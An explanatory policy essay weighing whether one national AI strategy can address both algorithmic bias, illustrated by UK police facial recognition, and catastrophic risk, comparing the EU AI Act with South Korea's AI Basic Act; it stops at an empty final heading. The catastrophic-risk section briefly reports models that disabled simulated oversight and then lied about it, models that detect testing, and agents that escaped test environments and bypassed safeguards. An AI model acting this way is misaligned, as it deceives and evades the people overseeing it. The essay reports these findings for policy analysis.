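# Whether a single national AI strategy can cover both bias and catastrophic risk

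## Bias, catastrophic risk and national AI strategies

A national AI strategy is a government's stated plan for benefiting from artificial intelligence (AI) and limiting its harm. In September 2026, the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for an AI law to protect people's rights, including the right not to be discriminated against, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for legislation on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, in *Guardrails for growth*. Governments elsewhere face the same two demands and must decide whether one national strategy can meet both.

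### Bias

Bias means systematic and unjustified differences in how an AI system treats groups of people, including unlawful discrimination. It does not include isolated errors or differences that have a relevant reason, such as a bank's refusal to lend to people who have no income.

British policing offers a recent, well-documented case of bias. Officers can search the Police National Database with a picture of a suspect, and an algorithm compares it with more than 19 million custody photographs and returns possible matches. The police call this retrospective facial recognition, to distinguish it from live cameras that scan a street. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the algorithm and found that it misidentified women, and Black and Asian people,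 much more often than white men. They also reported that police forces had successfully lobbied to use the biased system, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

The laboratory measured the false-positive identification rate, which is roughly how often a search returns a match for somebody who is not in the database. At a lower accuracy setting, the rate was 0.04 percent for white subjects, 4 percent for Asian subjects and 5.5 percent for Black subjects, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. A false match was therefore about 100 times as likely for an Asian person as for a white person, and nearly 140 times as likely for a Black person. These ratios may differ at other settings.

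A person whom the police wrongly suspect cannot tell from one arrest that such mistakes fall mostly on some groups. A laboratory had to compare error rates across groups to show this. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Emily Keaney, deputy commissioner of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), complained that even the ICO, the data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

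A year later, in November 2026, police inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities as suspects, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of a Guardian story. Some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead, which they must check before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Some users had uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. So the harm came partly from the developer, the organisation that builds an AI system, and partly from the deployer, the organisation that uses it on people, here a police force.

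### Catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Such harm could come from deliberate misuse, accidental failures or people losing control of a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is the broadest review of the evidence. It was written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It draws on work published before December 2025, which is already a little old for this subject.

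Much of the concern about misuse is about biology. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. People usually gain this practical knowledge only by working in a laboratory, and its scarcity has been one of the barriers to making a biological weapon. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such a weapon. Nobody has directly measured how much the models would help a real attacker. Such a study could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers set harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Early studies found little or no benefit over an internet search. A more recent one found that a model without safeguards helped substantially, but Bengio and colleagues want larger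 studies before treating the result as settled, and some experts think that equipment and regulated materials remain serious obstacles.

Evidence of misuse is firmer for cyberattacks, which criminals and state-linked groups already use AI to carry out. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself instead of only answering questions) found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Up to the end of 2025, AI had mostly made familiar attacks faster and more numerous. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

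AI accidents have caused many documented harms, but almost all of them are small. AI systems have invented legal precedents and given dangerous medical advice; in one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 percent of medical questions. Accidents could become catastrophic if they happened at a larger scale. Companies are starting to use agents in finance and energy management, where an agent can do damage before anyone checks its work. If many agents share one underlying model, they may all fail in the same way at the same time. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of such chain failures in systems already in use. One incident from 2026 came closer to the scale people fear. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, cites a false intelligence report by an AI system that could have escalated into warfare.

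Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. According to Bengio and colleagues, a system would need the ability to escape oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. The tendency can arise without anyone intending harm. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that nobody intended and that nobody could have detected from its behaviour in training.

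In laboratory tests, models have shown some of the abilities relevant to a loss of control. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a good test result is less reassuring than it used to be. At the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for a real loss of control, mainly because they could not carry out long plans. They added that the length of the tasks agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

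Some of this has since happened outside the laboratory. By November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had referred to agents that broke out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. Such incidents do not meet the definition as long as people can still shut the agent down, but they weaken the objection that the whole subject is hypothetical. Experts disagree widely about the probability. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will detect dangerous behaviour in time.

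### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Writers on AI policy have often called bias a "near-term" issue and catastrophe a "long-term" one. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that this pair of labels runs together four separate matters:

- **Capability:** whether the concern is about today's AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impact:** whether the effects on society are immediate or lie much further in the future.
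- **Certainty:** whether people understand the problem fairly well or have to speculate about it.
- **Extremity:** whether to consider harms of every size or to give priority to the very largest.

All four are matters of degree, and an issue can be "near" on one and "far" on another. Police facial recognition uses existing technology, and a laboratory has measured its errors. Yet Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that injustices from current algorithms might have long-lasting and even irreversible effects on inequality, which the phrase "near-term" tends to obscure. A biological attack with AI assistance would be extreme, and its likelihood is very uncertain, but it might require little more than currently available models. The false intelligence report is even harder to classify. Breese lists it among the harms that AI has already caused, rather than as a future catastrophe, although a war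 between major powers would be catastrophic.

The labels have also obscured what people disagree about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on such AI coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the exchange as a disagreement about whether work on the problem today was important and likely to succeed, which a dispute over dates could not settle.

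The labels "near-term" for bias and "long-term" for catastrophic risk are wrong even as statements about time. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) observe in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that bias will be around for the foreseeable future, while failures of control might do significant harm within a decade, if they have not already. They add that "near-term" can belittle people who work on bias by hinting that they are short-sighted, and that "long-term" flatters people who work on catastrophic risk.

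People have since come to expect catastrophic risks sooner. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the 2026 international report, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and now had some empirical evidence. Breese describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who believes that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. One researcher's belief is weak evidence about what will happen, but it shows that "long-term" is a poor description of the fear, since the end of the decade is about as far off as the next general election in many countries.

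### The two research communities

Most of the research on these harms comes from two loosely defined groups. The AI ethics community grew out of work on algorithmic bias and fairness, critical theory and the social study of science. Its members tend to see unfair AI as a product of unfair societies, and they give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. The AI safety community, which some call the alignment community, traces its concerns to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory. Many of its members want above all to prevent human extinction, and they consider the interests of future generations as well as those of people alive today. Bristow and colleagues think one of the deepest differences between the groups is a factual disagreement about whether AI agents that nobody can control are a realistic prospect.

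The dispute became widely visible in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Over 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and neglected harms that the industry was already causing.

Not everyone in the field belongs to one camp or the other. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found that the largest group dealt with "noise and outliers", the ordinary engineering problem of systems that fail on messy or unusual data. Their method made that result somewhat more likely, because they searched for papers with words such as "robust", stopped in November 2023, and left out the online forums where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. The review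 therefore represents published engineering work better than it represents the people who call themselves the AI safety community.

Individual researchers also work on both bias and catastrophic risk. Carina Prunkl, who criticised the near-term and long-term labels in 2020, was a lead writer of the 2026 international report, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh was in its writing group. The report nevertheless leaves out bias, which the 2025 edition covered. The 2026 edition has a narrower focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves fairness and human rights to other bodies, such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

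### Strategy, statute, regulator and budget

People who ask for "an AI policy" may mean a strategy, a statute, a regulator or a budget. A strategy is a plan that a government can publish or drop without changing anyone's legal duties. A statute is a law that can oblige companies and public bodies to do things they would rather not do, and it stays in force until the legislature changes it. A regulator is a public body with legal powers to enforce such duties, for example by demanding information or imposing fines. A budget is the money that pays for staff, testing and enforcement.

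A country can fund expert testing of AI without giving the testers legal powers. The UK's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has money and respected experts, and it tests frontier models. But it is not a regulator, and the UK has no statute on frontier AI safety. As the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted, the institute relies on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that it will see a model before release or hear about an incident. The Information Commissioner's Office does have legal powers over personal data, but it would struggle to use them on a bias that nobody had told it about.

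A joint policy is one that handles bias and catastrophic risk through a single plan, statute, regulator or budget. A government could therefore adopt a joint strategy and carry it out through two separate laws, or pass one law and have several regulators enforce it.

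## What it means for one strategy to cover both risks

A single national strategy can connect bias and catastrophic risk at four levels. From loosest to tightest, a government could mention both in one document, write rules on both into one statute, have one regulator enforce the rules on both, or weigh the two against each other in one budget. A country can skip a level, for instance by having one regulator enforce two separate statutes.

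### The four levels

A government can easily put both risks in one document, since a strategy changes nobody's legal duties. The strategy succeeds if it gives a named department a specific task on each risk, and a reader can check a year later whether the task was done. It fails if it lists projects for one risk but only expresses concern about the other.

To cover both risks, a shared statute must place each duty on whoever can reduce the risk. For a biological attack, that is mainly the model's developer. For an unfair rejection by a hiring tool, it may be the employer as much as the developer. Both sets of duties must also be in force. The statute fails as a joint policy if only one set is binding, or if a dispute over one set stops the whole law from passing.

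The main benefit of a shared regulator, which some people propose for the UK, should be that its teams share information. If testers notice that a frontier model rates some groups of people lower than others, the inspectors who deal with employers ought to hear about it quickly. The arrangement fails if the regulator hires experts on one risk and treats the other as secondary. Counting inspections and fines for each risk would reveal this failure, which an organisation chart would not show.

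A shared budget is the most demanding level, because officials have to decide how much of one harm to accept to prevent some of the other, not just list spending on both in the same spreadsheet. In theory the calculation is simple. The average harm a project prevents is the reduction in probability multiplied by the size of the harm, and money should move from one risk to the other until the last pound spent on each prevents the same amount of harm.

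Comparing the two risks becomes difficult when officials have to put numbers on them. Suppose a government has £10 million left and two proposals for spending it (all figures are invented). Audits of hiring tools would prevent 5,000 unfair rejections. Tests of frontier models would make a disaster that kills a million people slightly less likely. If the tests reduce its probability by one in 100,000, they save ten lives on average. If they reduce it by one in ten million, they save a tenth of a life. Nobody can measure which figure is right. Even if officials agreed on a probability, they would still have to decide how many unfair rejections are as bad as one death, which testing can't settle. A government succeeds at this level if it can tell the public what it gave up on one risk to pay for the other, and why. It fails if it just repeats last year's split, or if a minister presents a guess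 as a calculation.

The European Union and South Korea have both tried the second level, and their laws show how much a shared statute joins in practice.

### The EU AI Act

The EU is not a country, but its AI Act binds companies and public bodies in every member state. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its duties start later. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text, includes the changes the EU made in July 2026. Article 1 gives the whole Act one purpose, which combines trade and innovation with the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, which covers both common, moderate harms and rare, enormous ones. After these shared articles, the Act has separate rules for uses of AI and for AI models.

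Whether the high-risk rules apply depends on what people use a system for, not on the size of the model. The rules cover recruitment, employee evaluation, access to education, biometrics, critical infrastructure and other fields, according to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*, a guide for IT teams. A simple program that ranks CVs is normally high-risk, while a far more capable model that writes advertisements is not.

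Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, a hiring tool's training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The data must also suit the people on whom employers will use the tool, so records of past applicants in one country may not be suitable for another. The developer must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them, and identify gaps in the data. Article 10 sets no maximum difference between groups, so a developer could follow all these steps and still produce a tool that ranks one group lower, although ordinary discrimination law would still apply.

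To check whether a tool ranks applicants from an ethnic minority lower, a developer usually needs to know which applicants belong to that minority, but European data protection law restricts the use of such information. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, allows developers of high-risk systems to use it if no other data would work. They must restrict access to it, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Deployers and the developers of other systems and models, including frontier models, may now use it under the same conditions to look for bias, but the provision expressly does not require them to.

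An employer that uses the tool has its own duties, listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. It must follow the instructions, assign human oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must tell applicants that it is using the system to make or assist decisions about them. If it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and inform the supplier and the authorities. RTR, the Austrian regulator, points out that anyone seriously affected by a decision can also demand an explanation of AI's role in it.

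National market surveillance authorities, which police product rules in each EU member state, enforce most of these requirements. Equality bodies can obtain the documents they need through these authorities. But employers do not have to comply yet, because the EU has postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027.

The other set of rules applies to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Every developer of such a model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Heavier duties apply if the model has what the Act calls systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" needed for this classification if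 its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), and the Commission, the EU's executive, can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the extra duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm. The developer must also assess and mitigate the systemic risks, protect the model against cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act. It may follow a code of practice to show that it complies. A developer that neither follows the code nor meets a European standard must show the Commission that its own methods are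 adequate.

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them and impose penalties only from August 2026 (이 and 남, 2026, *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수*). Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website.

Some catastrophic risks may still fall outside these rules. The Act does not apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, or to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Article 55 does require developers to consider risks that stem from development, but a company that built a dangerous model and never released it might have no duties under that article. That matters for loss of control, because a model could escape oversight before it goes on sale.

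### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The law both promotes the AI industry and addresses safety and trust, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a summary by the US International Trade Administration. Eichen, writing for the privacy association IAPP, divides the law's duties into three tracks: transparency about companies' use of generative and high-impact AI, safety requirements for frontier models, and further duties for high-impact AI.

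High-impact AI corresponds roughly to the EU's high-risk uses. A system counts as high-impact if it falls in a field listed in South Korea's AI Basic Act and the risk is serious enough, according to *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), a news report on a legal seminar. The fields include hiring and lending, but lawyers are unsure whether they also cover insurance premiums, automated investment and decisions about existing staff.

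The law firm Cooley (2026) lists what a company must do if its system qualifies. The company must give a meaningful explanation of the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data. It also needs a plan to protect users, a way for people to intervene, and records of what it did to make the system safe. None of these duties includes examining the data for bias, which Article 10 requires in the EU. The closest requirement in the Korean Act is an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights, but a company need only "make efforts" to carry one out.

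Article 32 of South Korea's law covers the largest models, and Articles 33 to 35 cover high-impact AI. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall under both. Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to have a system for dealing with safety incidents. It applies to what Korean officials call high-performance AI. Cooley gives the compute threshold as 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. The developer of a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train would therefore have extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea. Better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same compute, so a frontier model could stay below the Korean threshold and still be dangerous.

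In South Korea one body, the Ministry of Science and ICT, is responsible for both sets of rules, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. So the country has reached the third level on paper. But the ministry's powers to punish are weak. Park (2026) reported a maximum fine of 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the ministry has put off all fines for at least a year. AlgeriaTech, a news site, lists what can lead to a fine: failing to appoint a local representative, failing to notify people, refusing an inspection or ignoring an order to correct a problem. By that list, a biased ranking would lead to a fine only if the ministry ordered the company to correct it and the company refused.

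Sources disagree about what the ministry can do during the grace period. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, reported that the grace period covers fact-finding investigations as well as fines, and Shin & Kim say the same. AlgeriaTech says the ministry can still investigate, issue orders and suspend a dangerous service. The first account is more credible, since a specialist news service and a Korean law firm agree on it. A critic writing for IAPP quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

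Members of the National Assembly are already trying to strengthen the Act against both kinds of risk. Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, they introduced nine bills to amend it, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Kim Sung-won, a conservative member, wants the state to designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety, and argues that the present law is inadequate for them. Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party wants high-impact AI to include systems that assign jobs and tasks to workers. Both bills would change the same statute, but neither depends on the other.

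### A frontier model that ranks job applicants

Suppose a retailer pays for access to a frontier model, adapts it with records of its past hiring, and uses it to rank applicants for jobs in France and South Korea. A recruiter looks at the ranking and decides whom to interview. Training the model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above both compute thresholds. Assume also that the European rules on high-risk uses already apply.

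In France, Article 55 requires the company that built the model to test for large-scale dangers and report serious incidents to the AI Office, whether or not anyone uses the model for hiring. The retailer probably does not take over those duties by adapting the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission wants most companies to be able to build on existing models without an excessive burden. That guidance is not binding, however, and the retailer could take on the duties if it adapted the model very extensively.

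The retailer becomes responsible for the hiring tool. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose counts as the resulting system's "provider", the Act's word for developer. The retailer is therefore both developer and deployer of the tool, so it has to examine its old hiring records for bias, organise human oversight and inform applicants.

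The retailer can examine its own records, but it has never seen most of the data that shaped the model. If the model learned from the internet to associate certain names with poor work, the retailer may discover this only from the rankings. To address this, Article 25 requires the original supplier to hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. Since the amendments of July 2026, a supplier that fails to do so can be fined.

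A supplier does not have to cooperate in this way if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A frontier developer could put that prohibition in its terms of use, and a retailer that converted the system anyway would have all the duties but little of the information. Another paragraph of Article 25 may help the retailer. It requires the developer of a high-risk tool and any company that supplies a model for it to agree in writing on information and technical access, and the exception for suppliers appears only in the paragraph on converted systems. The courts would have to decide whether a retailer could rely on this requirement against a developer that had forbidden hiring uses.

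In South Korea, the model's developer has the safety duties in Article 32, and hiring is a high-impact field, but it is unclear whether the retailer has any duties. 김 reported that at a seminar in November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won discussed a bank that builds its own AI to assess loan applications. Because the Korean Act applies to companies that "provide" AI, the bank could argue that it provides loans and only uses the AI internally, so it need not even tell applicants about it. Kang did not endorse this argument but wanted the law to rule it out. A retailer that ranks applicants with an in-house tool could argue the same. The EU Act has no such gap, because its definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use".

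Kang pointed out that when an employee uses an AI score to make the final decision, someone has to establish how much the score influenced the result before deciding whether the system is high-impact. A recruiter who reads every application may barely use the ranking, but one who interviews only the top 20 of 2,000 applicants has in effect used the model to reject the other 1,980.

The duties in the two places fall as follows.

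| Duty | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the frontier model for large-scale dangers | Model's developer | Model's developer |
| Examine the hiring data for bias | Retailer | No equivalent duty; the retailer should make efforts to assess effects on fundamental rights |
| Arrange human oversight of the ranking | Retailer | Retailer, if the Act covers in-house tools |
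| Tell applicants about the AI | Retailer | Retailer, if the Act covers in-house tools |
| Enforce the rules | Commission for the model, French authorities for the hiring tool | Science ministry for both |

The two sets of European rules connect when information about the model passes to the retailer. They may connect again if the model itself is biased and thousands of employers use it. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on fundamental rights that can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through all the products that companies build on a model. Discrimination by thousands of employers seems to fit that part of the definition, but the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer could argue that bias is not, because small, old models discriminate too. If that is right, the developer of a frontier model has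 no duty under Article 55 to look for the bias, however many employers use the model.

Incident reporting has a similar weakness. The Act defines a serious incident to include a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights, as well as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so a hiring tool that unlawfully discriminates could cause one. Under Article 26, an employer must first report a serious incident to the tool's provider. Here the retailer is the provider, so it would be reporting to itself and then to the French authorities. The company that built the model could correct the bias for everyone, but it would hear of the bias only if the contract required the retailer to report it or an authority made sure the company was told.

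In South Korea, the retailer would need the developer's help to explain the ranking and summarise the training data. Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, argued at the same seminar that the Act does not adequately cover how developers and operators share responsibility, or compensation for victims. The Korean Act thus puts both companies under one ministry but defines their duties to each other in less detail than the European Act does.

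### Joint policies, or two policies in one cover

Both laws are joint policies in the sense that each covers both risks in a single statute. It is harder to say whether the two sets of rules work better together. One test is to ask what would stop working if a legislature split each statute into two laws, one with the rules for uses and the other with the rules for powerful models.

Much of the EU Act would work the same way if it were split into two laws. One set of rules depends on how AI is used and the other on what a model can do, and in most cases different authorities enforce them. The law firm Steptoe observes that when the EU postponed the high-risk rules, it did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. On this reading, the Act combines a product-safety law and a frontier-model law under one title, with some shared definitions.

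The other reading starts from Article 25. The retailer cannot meet its obligations on bias without help from the model's developer, and the Act requires the developer to help, at least when it has not opted out. Two separate statutes could contain the same requirement, but their drafters would have to keep the definitions and exceptions consistent whenever either law changed. The Act also connects the two sets of rules when one company makes both the model and the tool. If the retailer had bought a finished hiring tool from the company that built the frontier model, the AI Office would supervise that company's work on both. The French authorities would remain responsible for the retailer as a deployer and could ask the AI Office to investigate the tool. The Office would have up to four months to say whether it would act.

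The first reading describes most of the EU Act better, but the exceptions could become important because many companies that build frontier models also sell finished products. When one of them sells a hiring tool, the same officials deal with both its bias and its catastrophic risk. In South Korea the connection is mainly administrative. One ministry handles both sets of rules, and the same grace period and modest scale of fines apply to both. If the National Assembly split the Act and left both parts with that ministry, the retailer and the model's developer would notice little difference.

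Neither law reaches the fourth level. The EU's amending regulation requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but does not specify how many people should examine hiring tools and how many frontier models. The office's managers will have to divide their staff between the two without a common measure of harm.

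## The case for treating the two risks together

Officials who put bias and catastrophic risk into one policy have to compare harms that nobody can measure on the same scale. Supporters of a joint policy give four reasons for doing so anyway: the risks have common causes, the same tools reduce both, small harms can add up to a catastrophe, and campaigners on the two issues get more done together. Some of these reasons support only a shared strategy, while others might justify a shared statute or regulator.

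### Shared causes

*The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) mentions two AI failures. Amazon's hiring algorithm learned from records in which the company had hired men more often, and it marked women down. Another system, which was supposed to learn to sort data quickly, deleted all the data instead. Both systems did well on the measure their developers had chosen but didn't do what the developers wanted. The sorting system did little harm, but a far more powerful system with the wrong goal might do a great deal of harm.

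Developers usually can't find such a mistake by looking inside a system, because what it has learned is spread over a huge number of numerical settings. They rely on tests, and a weak test will miss the problem. The company that sells the system usually also runs the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies objected to this in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). They pointed out that the companies knew far more than outsiders about their systems' limitations, had only weak obligations to tell governments, and had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The risks they listed ranged from deeper inequality to human extinction. The EU has since imposed stronger duties on frontier model developers.

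The causes of the two risks look less alike when one considers how to prevent each harm. Many AI ethics researchers trace bias to unfair societies, so a company could understand its model perfectly and still reproduce decades of unequal hiring. A model may contribute to a biological attack without malfunctioning, by doing exactly what the attacker asks. Opacity and weak testing therefore explain accidents and loss of control better than they explain misuse. The complaint that companies judge their own products applies better to both risks, since in each case somebody with an interest in selling the system decides how much risk to accept. That is a good reason for outside scrutiny of both, although two separate bodies could provide it.

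### Shared tools

The tools that might address both risks include outside audits, evaluator access, incident reporting, liability and whistleblower protection. Tokson and colleagues give the example of red teaming, or adversarial testing. Testers who check a model for abusive language also learn how easily people can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it holds.

To check the frontier model in the retailer's hiring tool for bias, auditors could submit thousands of pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the rankings. To check it for catastrophic risk, biologists could ask a version without safeguards to solve problems in laboratory protocols, and security experts could try to break the safeguards on the version that customers use. These tests require different skills, and a model that passes one may fail the other. But all the auditors need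 a legal right to examine the model before its release, enough time and computing power, and freedom to report bad results without the developer's permission. A legislature could grant these rights for every kind of test in a single law.

Critics of joint policy reply that different risks need different tools, and in this example they are right about the tests. An audit of the original model would also miss any bias from the retailer's own hiring records, so somebody would have to test the finished tool as well. But both kinds of testing require the same legal right to inspect, which is often the hardest thing for outsiders to obtain.

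Whistleblower protection may be easier to share, because it depends less on technical expertise. Suppose an engineer at a hiring-software company sees the product rank women lower in an internal test, and the company sells it anyway. Another engineer, at a frontier company, learns that managers released a model after it failed a test for biological misuse. Both may have signed confidentiality agreements and may fear losing their jobs. Hilton and colleagues proposed protections that do not depend on which risk an engineer has noticed. They asked companies to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

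The law may still treat the two engineers differently. Hilton and colleagues noted that ordinary whistleblower protection covers reports of illegal acts, and that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Discrimination in hiring is already illegal in many countries, while releasing a dangerous model may break no law. In a letter about a proposed US law to protect AI whistleblowers, Transparency International U.S. (2025) and its allies supported the proposal but refused to give up state AI laws in exchange for it. They argued that employees would have little reason to risk their livelihoods to report conduct that was no longer illegal. A shared whistleblower law therefore works only if separate rules prohibit specific conduct for each risk.

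Liability and incident reporting are harder to use for both risks. A company that has to compensate rejected applicants has a reason to test its product, and Tokson and colleagues expect liability for accidents, such as those involving self-driving cars, to encourage care more broadly. But no company could pay for a disaster that killed a million people, and once the damage exceeds everything a company owns, further damage adds nothing to the penalty. Incident reporting works better for accidents, which people notice, than for bias, which may appear only when somebody compares many cases, as with police facial recognition.

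### Small harms that add up

If bias could contribute to a catastrophe, a policy on catastrophic risk would have to deal with it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how this might happen. Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity can't recover. On the "decisive" hypothesis, such a catastrophe comes as an abrupt, large-scale event. The usual illustration is a superintelligent system told to make paperclips, which kills people so that they can't switch it off and turns the world's resources into paperclips.

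Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse that it can't reverse. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, where each emission seems minor. The process has four stages. It starts with a local fault, such as a trading error, which then spreads through connected systems. Feedback makes the fault larger, for instance when other systems build on the faulty output. Finally, the damage passes a threshold beyond which the whole system changes quickly.

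Kasirzadeh's main example is a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems would have destroyed civilisation on its own, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Financial markets collapse, and people who no longer trust what they read or see start to riot. Governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

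Bias plays only a small part in this scenario. Kasirzadeh includes discriminatory profiling among the rights violations that precede the collapse, but the blackouts and the market crash would happen without it. Discrimination might increase the distrust that makes recovery harder, though the scenario doesn't specify by how much. The accumulative argument therefore gives a government more reason to act on cybersecurity, disinformation and unemployment than on unfair hiring tools.

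Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without causing human extinction, and replies that the modern world is much more closely connected. One example is the Covid-19 pandemic, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. It shows how quickly a shock can spread, but it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because the world economy recovered. To the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring and computer simulations. Those would still have to show where the dangerous thresholds lie.

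Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a more damaging criticism, arguing that Kasirzadeh describes a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition because the account includes feedback that makes harms grow but not feedback that holds them back. When things get worse, people notice, and they organise, protest, vote and change the rules. The same criticism applies to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small shifts, without any hostile AI.

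Jedlička slightly overstates the point, because Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for temporary recoveries, and citizens in the scenario do resist surveillance, although governments respond with more of it. Still, the scenario doesn't explain why resistance would keep failing for years. This makes the collapse less likely than the scenario implies, but it is hardly a reason for inaction, because laws against the smaller harms are one way a society pushes back. Even Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before such systems arrive.

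Even if the accumulative hypothesis is right, it does not require a single regulator. Kasirzadeh wants central control of the most advanced AI, similar to that of nuclear weapons, and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings. The main advantage of this joint strategy over separate policies would be that someone has the job of noticing when problems in different sectors make each other worse.

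### Agreement without a common theory

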